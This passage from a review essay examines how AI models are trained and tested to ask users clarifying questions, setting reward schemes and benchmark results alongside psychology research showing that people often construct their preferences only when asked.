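H is the set of deleted details, w_i is the importance of detail i, and χ_i is 1 if the new description contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four deleted details have importances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the assistant recovers all but the first. Its reward is 1.1 / 2.0, or 0.55.

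The researchers gave every detail the same weight in training, which would make the reward in this example 0.75. They report that weighted and unweighted scores ranked their test results in the same order. But equal weights don't fit well with their example of a furniture catalogue, where the table matters more than the food. In both versions, the importance of a detail comes from a language model's estimate, not from a user's purpose.

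For each request, the assistant has 32 separate conversations. Training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the conversations that scored above the group's average. A detail that the assistant can guess from the request tends to appear in all 32 descriptions, so it gives no conversation an advantage. Training therefore favours questions that reveal what the assistant couldn't have guessed.

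The researchers trained one version with a patient simulated user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient one, who could stop at any time. This table shows the share of deleted details each version recovered with a patient user on 78 new requests.

| Assistant | No questions | One question per deleted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
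| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Training made little difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so the improvement came from its questions and not from better guesses. Training with an impatient user gave no advantage when the test user was also impatient. In that test, the version trained with a patient user recovered slightly more than the version trained with an impatient one, 69.1% against 65.9%.

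During training, the assistant never had to decide when to stop asking questions. In tests where they could decide, the trained versions stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they asked one question per deleted detail.

#### The experiment with people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, until the participant chose to stop and see the resulting image. The 76 participants each did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the version trained on a patient user, for a total of 456 rounds.

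The researchers measured similarity by turning texts and images into lists of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest possible score. The last two rows of this table show how much closer the result came to the original than the participant's first prompt did.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
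| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The paper's main estimates of the training's effect are 0.0337 for descriptions (95% confidence interval 0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for images (0.0045 to 0.0237). These are larger than the differences in the table, but they compare rounds with the same photograph and the same number of questions. Participants answered about two fewer questions with the trained assistant, so the table better reflects what they gained. The conversation improved the result about twice as much with the trained assistant, but both improvements were small. The similarity scores also can't show whether participants liked the images better.

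Fewer questions don't necessarily mean less work. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The training limited the number of questions but not their length, which probably led the assistant to ask for more in each one. Rounds were still a minute and a half shorter, but some of the time saved may have been time spent waiting, because the trained assistant generated less than half as much text, including its hidden reasoning.

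### Three other rewards

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the choice of question separately from the decision to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer:

G = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it)

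Suppose a company's accounts give one figure for 2018 and another for 2019, and the user's reply, "as of December 31, 2019", raises the probability of the right figure from 30% to 90%. G is then about 1.1. CIGAsk also adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if it asks about a clear one or doesn't ask about an ambiguous one.

On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CIGAsk scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for a version trained only on example conversations. It asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Only 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous, so at those rates about three in five of the requests it asked about would have been clear. Without the adjustment for when to ask, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests.

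*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the value-of-information rule. It runs the agent several times from the same point in a simulated conversation, both with a particular question and without it. The value of the question is the difference in average success. If an agent booking a flight succeeds in 70% of runs after asking about an arrival deadline and in 50% otherwise, the question is worth 20 percentage points. A question about the user's favourite airline is worth nothing if both available flights are with the same one. Unlike the textbook value of information, this value can be negative, because the agent may misuse the answer.

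In CLEAT, a small separate model learns to predict the value of each question, and the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative. Several of its other leads, such as 24.9% against 24.2% in customer service for a telephone company, were smaller than the variation between runs.

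#### Questions the user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) add the condition that the user must be able to answer the question. They use software bug reports from which a language model has removed some information. Someone who reports a bug can usually supply the error message, but probably can't say in what order the program's internal components run.

Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, learned from a reward with four equal parts. It scored well if its questions did the following:

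- avoided what the report already said;
- suited the particular fault instead of repeating a stock list;
- asked for something that the original, complete report contained;
- concerned the kinds of information that most affect success, above all error messages.

A separate coding agent then tried to fix 250 faults using the answers.

| Source of questions | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
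|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three faults, so its main advantage is that it needed fewer questions. In a separate analysis, asking more questions brought little further success, and users could answer a smaller share of them.

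Leaving out the reward for answerable questions removed nearly all the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent's work by cluttering the information it uses. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the loss. Even with the reward, most questions asked for something the user couldn't supply or had already supplied.

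### A simulated user who always knows

All these methods give the simulated user a definite intent or a correct answer. *CLAM*, an early framework for asking about ambiguous questions, simulated users in much the same way, by giving a language model privileged information. This makes training cheap and scoring objective, because the researchers know what the assistant ought to find out.

As with the LHAW tasks, though, success shows only that the assistant can retrieve a determinate intent. If researchers delete the word "central" from a complete request for a Lisbon hotel, the assistant gets full credit for asking "central or quiet?" and recovering the missing word. Every clear answer in training comes from an intent that already existed, so the assistant has no reason to treat "central" differently when a real user makes up that answer on the spot.

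The reward for answerable questions has a related weakness. It treats a question as answerable if the original report contains the answer. If the person reporting a fault had not decided whether to repair the existing code or rewrite it, a question about that choice would earn no more than a question about the program's hidden workings that the person could not answer. Yet asking about the choice might prompt a useful decision.

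Selecting complete requests also leaves out many users whose intent is indeterminate. Zhang, Bao and colleagues began with about 100,000 real requests and kept 5%. They discarded 6% because those requests had too little detail to remove any. Some of those users probably knew what they wanted and wrote carelessly, but others may have had very little in mind. The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't capture preferences that emerge or change during a conversation.

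#### Why this can reward too many questions

If the simulated user in training has an answer to everything, almost any question about a missing detail can earn a reward. Suppose a request lacks five details, and the model gains 0.2 for each detail it recovers and loses 0.05 for each question it asks. With a simulated user who knows all five, asking five questions earns 0.75 and asking two earns 0.30. A real user may have decided only two of the five. The other three questions would recover nothing, although they earned just as much in training.

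Some published results fit this pattern. Zhang, Knox and Choi got their best scores by always asking. *IntentRL* (2026), a method that trains research agents to question the user before searching, produced its best reports when allowed up to nine rounds of questions, but a simulated user shows no fatigue over nine rounds unless its designers build that in.

Researchers usually check for over-asking with complete requests. After Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained it, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions in response to 88% to 91% of incomplete requests and only 5% of complete ones. But the test didn't include requests with a gap the user was happy to let the assistant fill, so an assistant that asks about every gap would do very well.

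*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a gap in a programming request matters before asking about it, and requires no training. For each possible question, a language model supplies two plausible answers and writes three programs based on each. CONTRA runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two answers lead to consistently different results. Averaged over four models, its questions scored 41 out of 100 against a list of correct ones, compared with 27 for the best alternative method.

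If every free room in a hotel is on the second floor, this check would filter out a question about high or low floors, whether or not the user had a preference. It can't show whether the user has a view on the remaining questions.

#### Less cooperative simulated users

Some researchers have made simulated users more difficult. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains them to show 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, including incomplete answers, changing requirements and refusal to clarify. But a simulated user can only withhold information it has, so it is still hiding an answer rather than lacking one.

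Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, go further by letting a question change what the simulated user wants. An agent's question about a product feature may lead the user to switch to a different set of requirements without saying so. These changes reduced the agents' success, but the user always moves from one definite intent to another. The researchers also fixed the number of opportunities for change, so that agents that asked more questions would not face more changes. This makes the comparison between agents fairer, but it means the test can't show whether more questions make people change their minds more often. Kim and colleagues' DiscoverLLM instead simulates users whose preferences develop as they see drafts.

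### What real people add

The main tests of CIGAsk, CLEAT and CLARITI used only simulated users. The image experiment is especially valuable because it showed that questions learned from a simulated user also worked better with people who wrote their own requests and could stop whenever they liked. It also revealed a mistake in the simulation. The impatient simulated user stopped after a random number of questions, regardless of their quality, but people stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

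Participants typically wrote 74 words in their first prompt, yet they left out details of a photograph in front of them. People evidently omit a lot that they could easily report, and good questions can recover some of it.

But the photograph also guaranteed that participants had something to report, such as the colour of a car, when the assistant asked. Participants in the product-search study described earlier also had a particular product to find. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their task provided a "stable target", and that people who delegate work often have uncertain or changing preferences. Someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast, and has no photograph to copy, may have to make up the details of the table when the assistant asks about it.

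Studies based on records of everyday use do not give people a target, but they still rely on the assumption that each user has a definite intent. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions on a commercial agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wrote and what the user wanted. The judges compared the user's messages with an intent that the platform had recorded for the session, so even a user who began with no definite intent would have had one on record.

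## Do people have an answer before they are asked?

People often know which of two things they prefer without knowing how much they prefer it. In one experiment, more than 95% of participants valued a highly rated wine above an ordinary one, but the price they offered for either depended partly on the last two digits of their social security number. The Lisbon user may well have an answer ready if an assistant asks whether the parents would rather sleep well or be near the bars, but may have to make one up if it asks how many euros a night a quiet street is worth.

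Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed the evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked, and that how they do so depends on the way the question is asked. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views. At one extreme is the view that people hold a definite value for everything, so a researcher need only ask clearly. At the other is the view that they hold a few basic values and have to work out what those imply for each new question. Fischhoff thought the right view depended on the topic.

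### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between bets in pairs such as this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. After roughly an hour of other work, the students saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If choices and prices came from the same stored values, the bet a student had chosen would also get the higher price. The table shows the results for six pairs.

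| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose each type of bet about half the time, but they nearly always put the higher price on the riskier one. Among the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, pricing the riskier one higher. Carelessness can't explain this, because careless students would have reversed about as often in the other direction. They weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't.

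Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. On average, the students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above what they were worth. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more to them. One participant in a later experiment said his valuation of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

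The size of the effect depended on the task. When 66 other students named the most they would pay for a bet, they reversed in 51% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet, compared with 83% for selling prices. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money and made every decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They still reversed in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. The researchers then interviewed the 11 who had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six agreed fairly readily, three gave way only after learning that someone could exploit their answers to take points from them repeatedly, and two refused.

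In one interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. A researcher who repeated only one method would have concluded that he had a settled preference, for the safer bet if the method was choice and for the riskier bet if it was pricing.

The finding has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result in 1979 but reproduced it. It applies, though, to options that are better in different ways, as when the safer bet has better odds and the riskier one has a larger prize. The Lisbon hotels also differ in this way, so a user might choose the quiet hotel over the central one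 with a view but name a higher price for the central one.

### Prices from a social security number

An arbitrary number can also shift people's answers, an effect known as *anchoring*. In the wine experiment from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), 55 business students looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew they might have to buy one of the products on those terms. The table compares students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth with those whose numbers were in the highest fifth.

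| Product | Average price offered, lowest numbers | Average price offered, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Both groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. On their account, people have a range of acceptable prices and no exact figure, so something irrelevant can determine their first answer, and they then keep later answers consistent with it.

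The students may not have known what owning a trackball was like, so the researchers ran further experiments with an unpleasant noise that participants had just heard through headphones. In one experiment, 132 people said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents wanted 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds. Yet participants' prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise, from an average of 28 cents for ten seconds to 66 cents for a minute.

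Another experiment tested whether the first number has a lasting influence. Forty-four people priced three different noises after considering offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and those who had started at 10 asked for 45, although the most recent number should have pulled them the other way. Similarly, if a user improvises an answer to an assistant's first question, their later answers may agree with it, and that agreement will make it look as if they had wanted these things all along.

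In one version of the experiment, participants with high social security numbers wanted $5.76 to hear the noise again, and those with low numbers wanted $3.55. But the numbers made no difference when participants ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was, but not how much money would make up for it.

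*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a 2006 paper by the same three researchers, questions even this much. Ariely first asked some students about paying to hear him read poetry, and others about being paid to come. Those asked about paying were more willing to attend for free. The first question had led students to see the reading as a treat or a chore, and presumably few of them had a firm view on that beforehand.

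#### How large the effect is

Later experiments usually found weaker effects. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments. They used the result to argue for caution about striking first findings, which are more likely to be false when studies are small and many teams are investigating the same question. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied in *A Misdiagnosed Failure-to-Replicate* that the new result was entirely consistent with the original.

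*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) gives a better estimate of the effect's size because it combines 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). The correlations for the six products in the original experiment were higher, at 0.32 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.27 means the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices, so it shifts most people's answers slightly but doesn't determine them.

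The effect depends heavily on the kind of number. In the same analysis, the correlation was 0.21 for openly random numbers and 0.42 for numbers with some connection to the product. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger meta-analysis covering judgments of all kinds, finds a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one for random numbers. It also finds smaller effects when participants have money at stake, while Li and colleagues find no clear difference.

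These results weaken the claim that prices are arbitrary, because people who follow a relevant number may be learning from it. Someone who doesn't know what hotels cost in Lisbon can reasonably take "Would €250 a night be all right?" as a sign that €250 is normal. But the problem is at least as serious for an assistant trying to find out what the user already had in mind, because the numbers in its questions are nearly always relevant, and relevant numbers influence answers more than irrelevant ones.

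### Opinions about a law that did not exist

People who answer a question about something that doesn't exist can't be reporting what they already thought about it. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), by George Bishop and colleagues, interviewers in the Cincinnati area told people that some wanted to repeal a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act" and asked whether they agreed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion. When the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on the matter, the share fell to a tenth or less.

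So most people admitted that they didn't know without being invited to, and most of the rest admitted it when invited. Those who gave an opinion may not have been answering at random. Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith, who ran a similar study in Britain in 2010, concluded that people work out what the question probably means and apply their general political outlook to it. Their opinion about the act is therefore new, but it comes from an outlook they already had. In the same way, a user who has never thought about Lisbon's districts may answer a question about them based on a long-standing dislike of crowds.

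A "no preference" option, which these results seem to recommend adding to every question an assistant asks, also attracts people who do have a view. Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments on it in 2002. People were most likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, made little effort, or had already answered many questions. If removing the option had forced people to invent opinions, answers should have been less consistent over time, but they were not. A user who answers "no preference" may therefore have none, or may not want to think about it just then.

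Real political issues produce a milder version of the problem. Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers changed so much that he thought many of them had no opinion. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same pattern even among people with perfectly stable opinions, since someone in the middle of a scale could fall on either side of a badly worded question. After allowing for this, he found opinions to be much more stable than Converse had. Inconsistent answers can therefore come from an unsettled preference or a badly worded question, and the answers alone don't show which.

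### When asking changes what people do

Asking people what they will do can change what they do. In 1980, Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half said they would. When somebody telephoned a few days later with the actual request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Many of the predictions were wrong, but making them seems to have changed what people did. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein reported that households that answered a single question about whether they meant to buy a car were about a third more likely to buy one in the next six months.

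Most effects of this kind are much smaller than Sherman's. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests of whether asking people about their intentions changes their later behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) looked only at randomized trials on health. They found an average effect of 0.09 and signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. In a small experiment on voting in 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues raised turnout by about 25 percentage points by asking students whether they expected to vote. When Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment in 2003 with over a thousand voters, they detected no effect on turnout.

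Wood and colleagues found the largest effects for behaviour that was easy and socially approved, such as giving to charity. Few of an assistant's questions are about behaviour like that. Preferring a central hotel, for example, is not a matter of social duty. The more likely risk is that asking draws attention to a feature. A user who would never have thought about a view may start to want one after being asked "Does the room need a view?" The user's answer would then be sincere, but partly caused by the question.

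### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that asking for reasons won't help an assistant tell a real preference from an improvised one. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and had them point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked what they liked about it. In a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials, or about a quarter including those who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained why they had picked a face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning features that their original choice didn't have.

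People often fail to notice that a product they chose has been swapped, even when they can taste it. In a supermarket, Hall and colleagues (2010) had 180 shoppers compare two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the products before offering a second taste of the favourite. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson and colleagues later found that a swap could also influence what people wanted. Participants who had been given the face they had not chosen were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again.

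The shoppers may still have had a preference while they were tasting. They may have liked the first jam better and not compared the second spoonful with their memory of it, since people rarely have reason to suspect a switch. But the experiments show that people can give fluent, sincere reasons for a preference they never had. If an assistant asks why a user wants a central hotel and the user says "so I can walk to dinner", the answer helps with finding a restaurant nearby, but it isn't evidence that the user wanted a central hotel when they typed the request.

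### The case for preferences that people discover

In 1996 Charles Plott, who had reproduced the preference reversals, proposed a different explanation for them. Under his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and later ones come closer to what they want. The hypothesis predicts that people who start with different answers should end up with the same one, which the view that preferences are constructed does not predict.

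Some evidence supports this. James Cox and David Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their prices generally agreed with their choices. But when Ariely and colleagues auctioned the noise to groups of six to eight people, bids converged within each group and still differed widely between groups. Groups that had first considered $1 received an average of 59 cents per noise, and groups that had first considered 10 cents received 8 cents. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions tend to move their bids towards the last market price. Agreement after practice may therefore mean that people have discovered their own preferences or copied each other's.

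In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Itamar Simonson accepts that people construct many of the answers they give, but argues that they also have *inherent* preferences, including for things they have not yet come across. A shopper may not know whether a medium pillow suits them until they have slept on it. If asked in the shop, they would be guessing, but their reaction the next morning would depend on their body and habits, which the question did not create. Simonson also points out that researchers design their experiments to bring out the influence of context, so the results are a poor guide to how much of everyday preference is stable.

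This view fits the noise experiments better than it may seem to, because the number participants had considered changed the dollar price they put on the noise but not how much they disliked it. It also fits Kim and colleagues' assumption that an assistant's drafts bring out what a user was already disposed to want. But it is hard to test, because almost any reaction to something new can be interpreted as expressing a preference the person already had, though Plott does specify what would count against his version.

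Both views imply that experience should make answers steadier. Eloise Coupey, Julie Irwin and John Payne (1998) compared asking people to choose between two products with asking them to adjust a feature until the two were equally good. Whether the methods agreed depended on how familiar people were with that type of product. But familiarity doesn't steady every kind of answer. In a 2017 experiment on anchoring, Jozef Bavolár found that experience with a product made no difference to the effect. The students in the first anchoring experiment were presumably familiar with chocolate too, though most would have had far more practice at choosing chocolates than at deciding the most they would pay for a box.

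### Preferences collected to train AI

If people construct preferences on the spot, a language model trained on their rankings or ratings of responses may learn from how the question was asked.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this directly. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game about driving a delivery vehicle across a grid, and then compared pairs of short routes. A route could have earned more points so far while leaving the vehicle badly placed to reach its goal. Each group of nine people saw a different question:

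- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers then checked how well two formulas predicted the answers. One adds up the points earned on the route, and the other measures how far the route fell short of the best possible play. Asking about immediate outcomes brought people's answers closer to the first formula's predictions, by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making brought them slightly closer to the second formula's predictions, but the difference was not significant.

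In a follow-up with ten people per group, the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Neither new wording had a significant effect in the intended direction, but "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved answers towards an unintended formula. Displaying the points, or training people to calculate them, had much clearer effects than any change of wording.

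This experiment shows that wording affects the preferences people express, but not that people construct those preferences when asked. The participants had all learned the same goal beforehand, and the three questions mean different things. Someone with settled views could say that one route had the better immediate outcome and the other showed better judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They set out to change how people report their preferences without changing the underlying goal. An assistant's wording could mislead it even when a user's preferences are settled. For example, it might ask which hotel is "nicest" and book that one, when the user would have named a different hotel as more suitable.

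A better test of whether people construct their answers when asked would change the wording of a question but keep its meaning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two existing data sets. In one of them, PluriHarms, 100 people had rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of requests they judged equivalent. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

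That person may have had a firm view about sabotaging reactors but failed to recognize sabotage in the second request, which a reader without technical knowledge could take to be about efficiency. If so, the rating reflects a misunderstanding rather than an unformed preference. The other data set, PRISM, avoids this problem because some people rated the same exchange more than once. One of them rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

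Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 such cases as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no view but had to give a number, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, the same person rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the person probably had a different impression each time.

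These proportions don't show how common constructed preferences are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for rating differences of at least 15 points and chose between the two categories mainly by content. For example, they counted differing ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. People were fairly consistent across most pairs of similar items in PRISM, with ratings differing by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs. The paper also reports that a typical participant was inconsistent in more than half of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure unless a few people supplied a large number of consistent pairs.

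Inconsistent ratings may still have serious consequences. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the participants also gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistent ratings did not simply cancel out. This may be partly because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers have not tested whether removing unstable ratings produces a better model.

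The researchers also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which remained among participants who passed attention checks and depended on the wording and type of content. They still consider some constructed preferences useful. Someone who chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from.

Methods that elicit preferences usually don't distinguish between preferences people already have and those they form when asked. Despite its title, *Preference Construction*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues, assumes that each person starts with an intrinsic scoring rule and makes every comparison according to it, with some error. The method's confidence in its estimate grows as answers accumulate. It would grow in the same way if a person's first answer was arbitrary and their later ones agreed with it,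 and the method would describe the result as their true preference.

### Signs that the answer came first

Fischhoff listed conditions under which people are likely to have a value ready: they have faced the issue before and lived with the consequences, it matters to them, it has few parts, and it doesn't require them to compare very different things or act in conflicting roles. The Lisbon user's fixed budget meets nearly all of these conditions. The choice of district meets few of them for someone who has never been to the city. The question of how much to pay for the parents' comfort meets even fewer, because the user has to weigh money against comfort while being both a generous child and a cautious customer.

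Drawing on survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues name four marks of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person actually does, and fits with their related attitudes. Some of these marks can appear more easily than others without a genuine preference. The student with the 400-point bet was stable over three repetitions, and the people pricing noises gave answers that fitted together well. Agreement between different methods, such as choosing and pricing, is stronger evidence of a genuine preference than repetition of either.

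An invented example shows how much an assistant could learn by asking twice. Suppose half of users have a settled view on districts and give the same answer to two differently worded questions 95% of the time. The other half answer at random, so their answers match 50% of the time. If a user's answers conflict, the chance that they had a settled view drops from 50% to 9%. If the answers match, it rises only to 66%. If users without a view remember their first answer and repeat it 90% of the time, a match raises the chance to just 51%. Conflicting answers to clear questions are therefore good evidence that a user has no settled view, while matching answers within one conversation are weak evidence that they have one.

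The most reliable signs that a user already had a preference come from before the question, because the question can't have produced them. If the user booked quiet hotels for their parents on the last three trips, or mentioned in the original request that their mother is a light sleeper, then a user who answers "quiet" very probably wanted a quiet hotel before being asked. If the only evidence for "central" is that the user said yes when the assistant offered it, they may have preferred it all along or may equally have just decided.

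## What can an assistant do when the user has no preference yet?

To give the user something to react to or learn from, an assistant can show examples, write a draft, explain what a choice involves, or act on an assumption and say so. In small studies, most people who could not answer a question gave an answer after seeing examples or reading an explanation, and writers found useful changes they would not have thought to request. There is much less evidence on whether different examples would have led the same people to want something else. Questions can also help people work out what they want, particularly questions about things they do know.

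### What a question can't settle

Saracay and colleagues sort the features of a product by what a person needs before they can form a preference. Their model of the user, CoPref, takes its three categories from research in economics on how buyers judge goods:

- *Search features*, such as price or size, need only a question.
- *Experience features*, such as the shape of a collar, need examples, because people know what they like only when they see it.
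- *Credence features*, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, need an explanation, because most people don't know what difference it makes.

The same feature can fall into different categories for different people. A dressmaker can probably name a fabric at once, while most shoppers can't.

In the sweater study described earlier, 11 of the 25 participants needed examples for some features and explanations for others, and the other 14 needed only one kind of help. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples of a feature and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

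These figures show that people became able or willing to answer, but not that they had formed a preference. Saracay and colleagues counted any written reply as success and had no comparison group that simply answered the same question twice. Someone who has just looked at several collars will usually type something even without a preference, just as about a third of people will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. The count may also miss some successes. The researchers treated "I don't care" as a settled view when a participant chose it at the start, but did not count it as a preference when a participant chose it after seeing examples, even though learning that collars don't matter to you is useful.

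The study also doesn't show how much a better question could have helped. Participants saw questions like "What neckline do you prefer for the sweater?", with no necklines listed. Some of those who asked for examples might have been able to answer "V-neck or round?"

### Shopping with a simulated beginner

CoShop, a benchmark by the same researchers, tests whether agents can help users of this kind. It has 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user has a target, which is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly, but starts out aware of only a few of its features. A test has four stages:

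1. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items.
2. The agent searches the catalogue more thoroughly on its own.
3. The agent writes a report recommending five items.
4. The user picks one of the five, judging only by the features on which they have formed a preference.

The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target, so an agent can find the right item and still fail because the user doesn't know enough to recognize it. With clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target in 65% of its reports, but users picked it in only 56% of tests.

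Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on average when it received every preference at the start, and 27.6% with users who had to develop their preferences. Part of that drop comes from having to converse at all. The GPT-5.2 results better isolate the effect of undeveloped preferences, because Saracay and colleagues also tested that model with users who could answer any question. It scored 57.0% with those users and 27.7% with users who needed examples and explanations for some features.

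| Model | Target picked: clothes, films, books | Turns used | Questions | Examples shown | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42%, 46%, 20% | 5.0 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56%, 21%, 6% | 2.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37%, 35%, 11% | 3.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33%, 15%, 1% | 5.0 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 0 |
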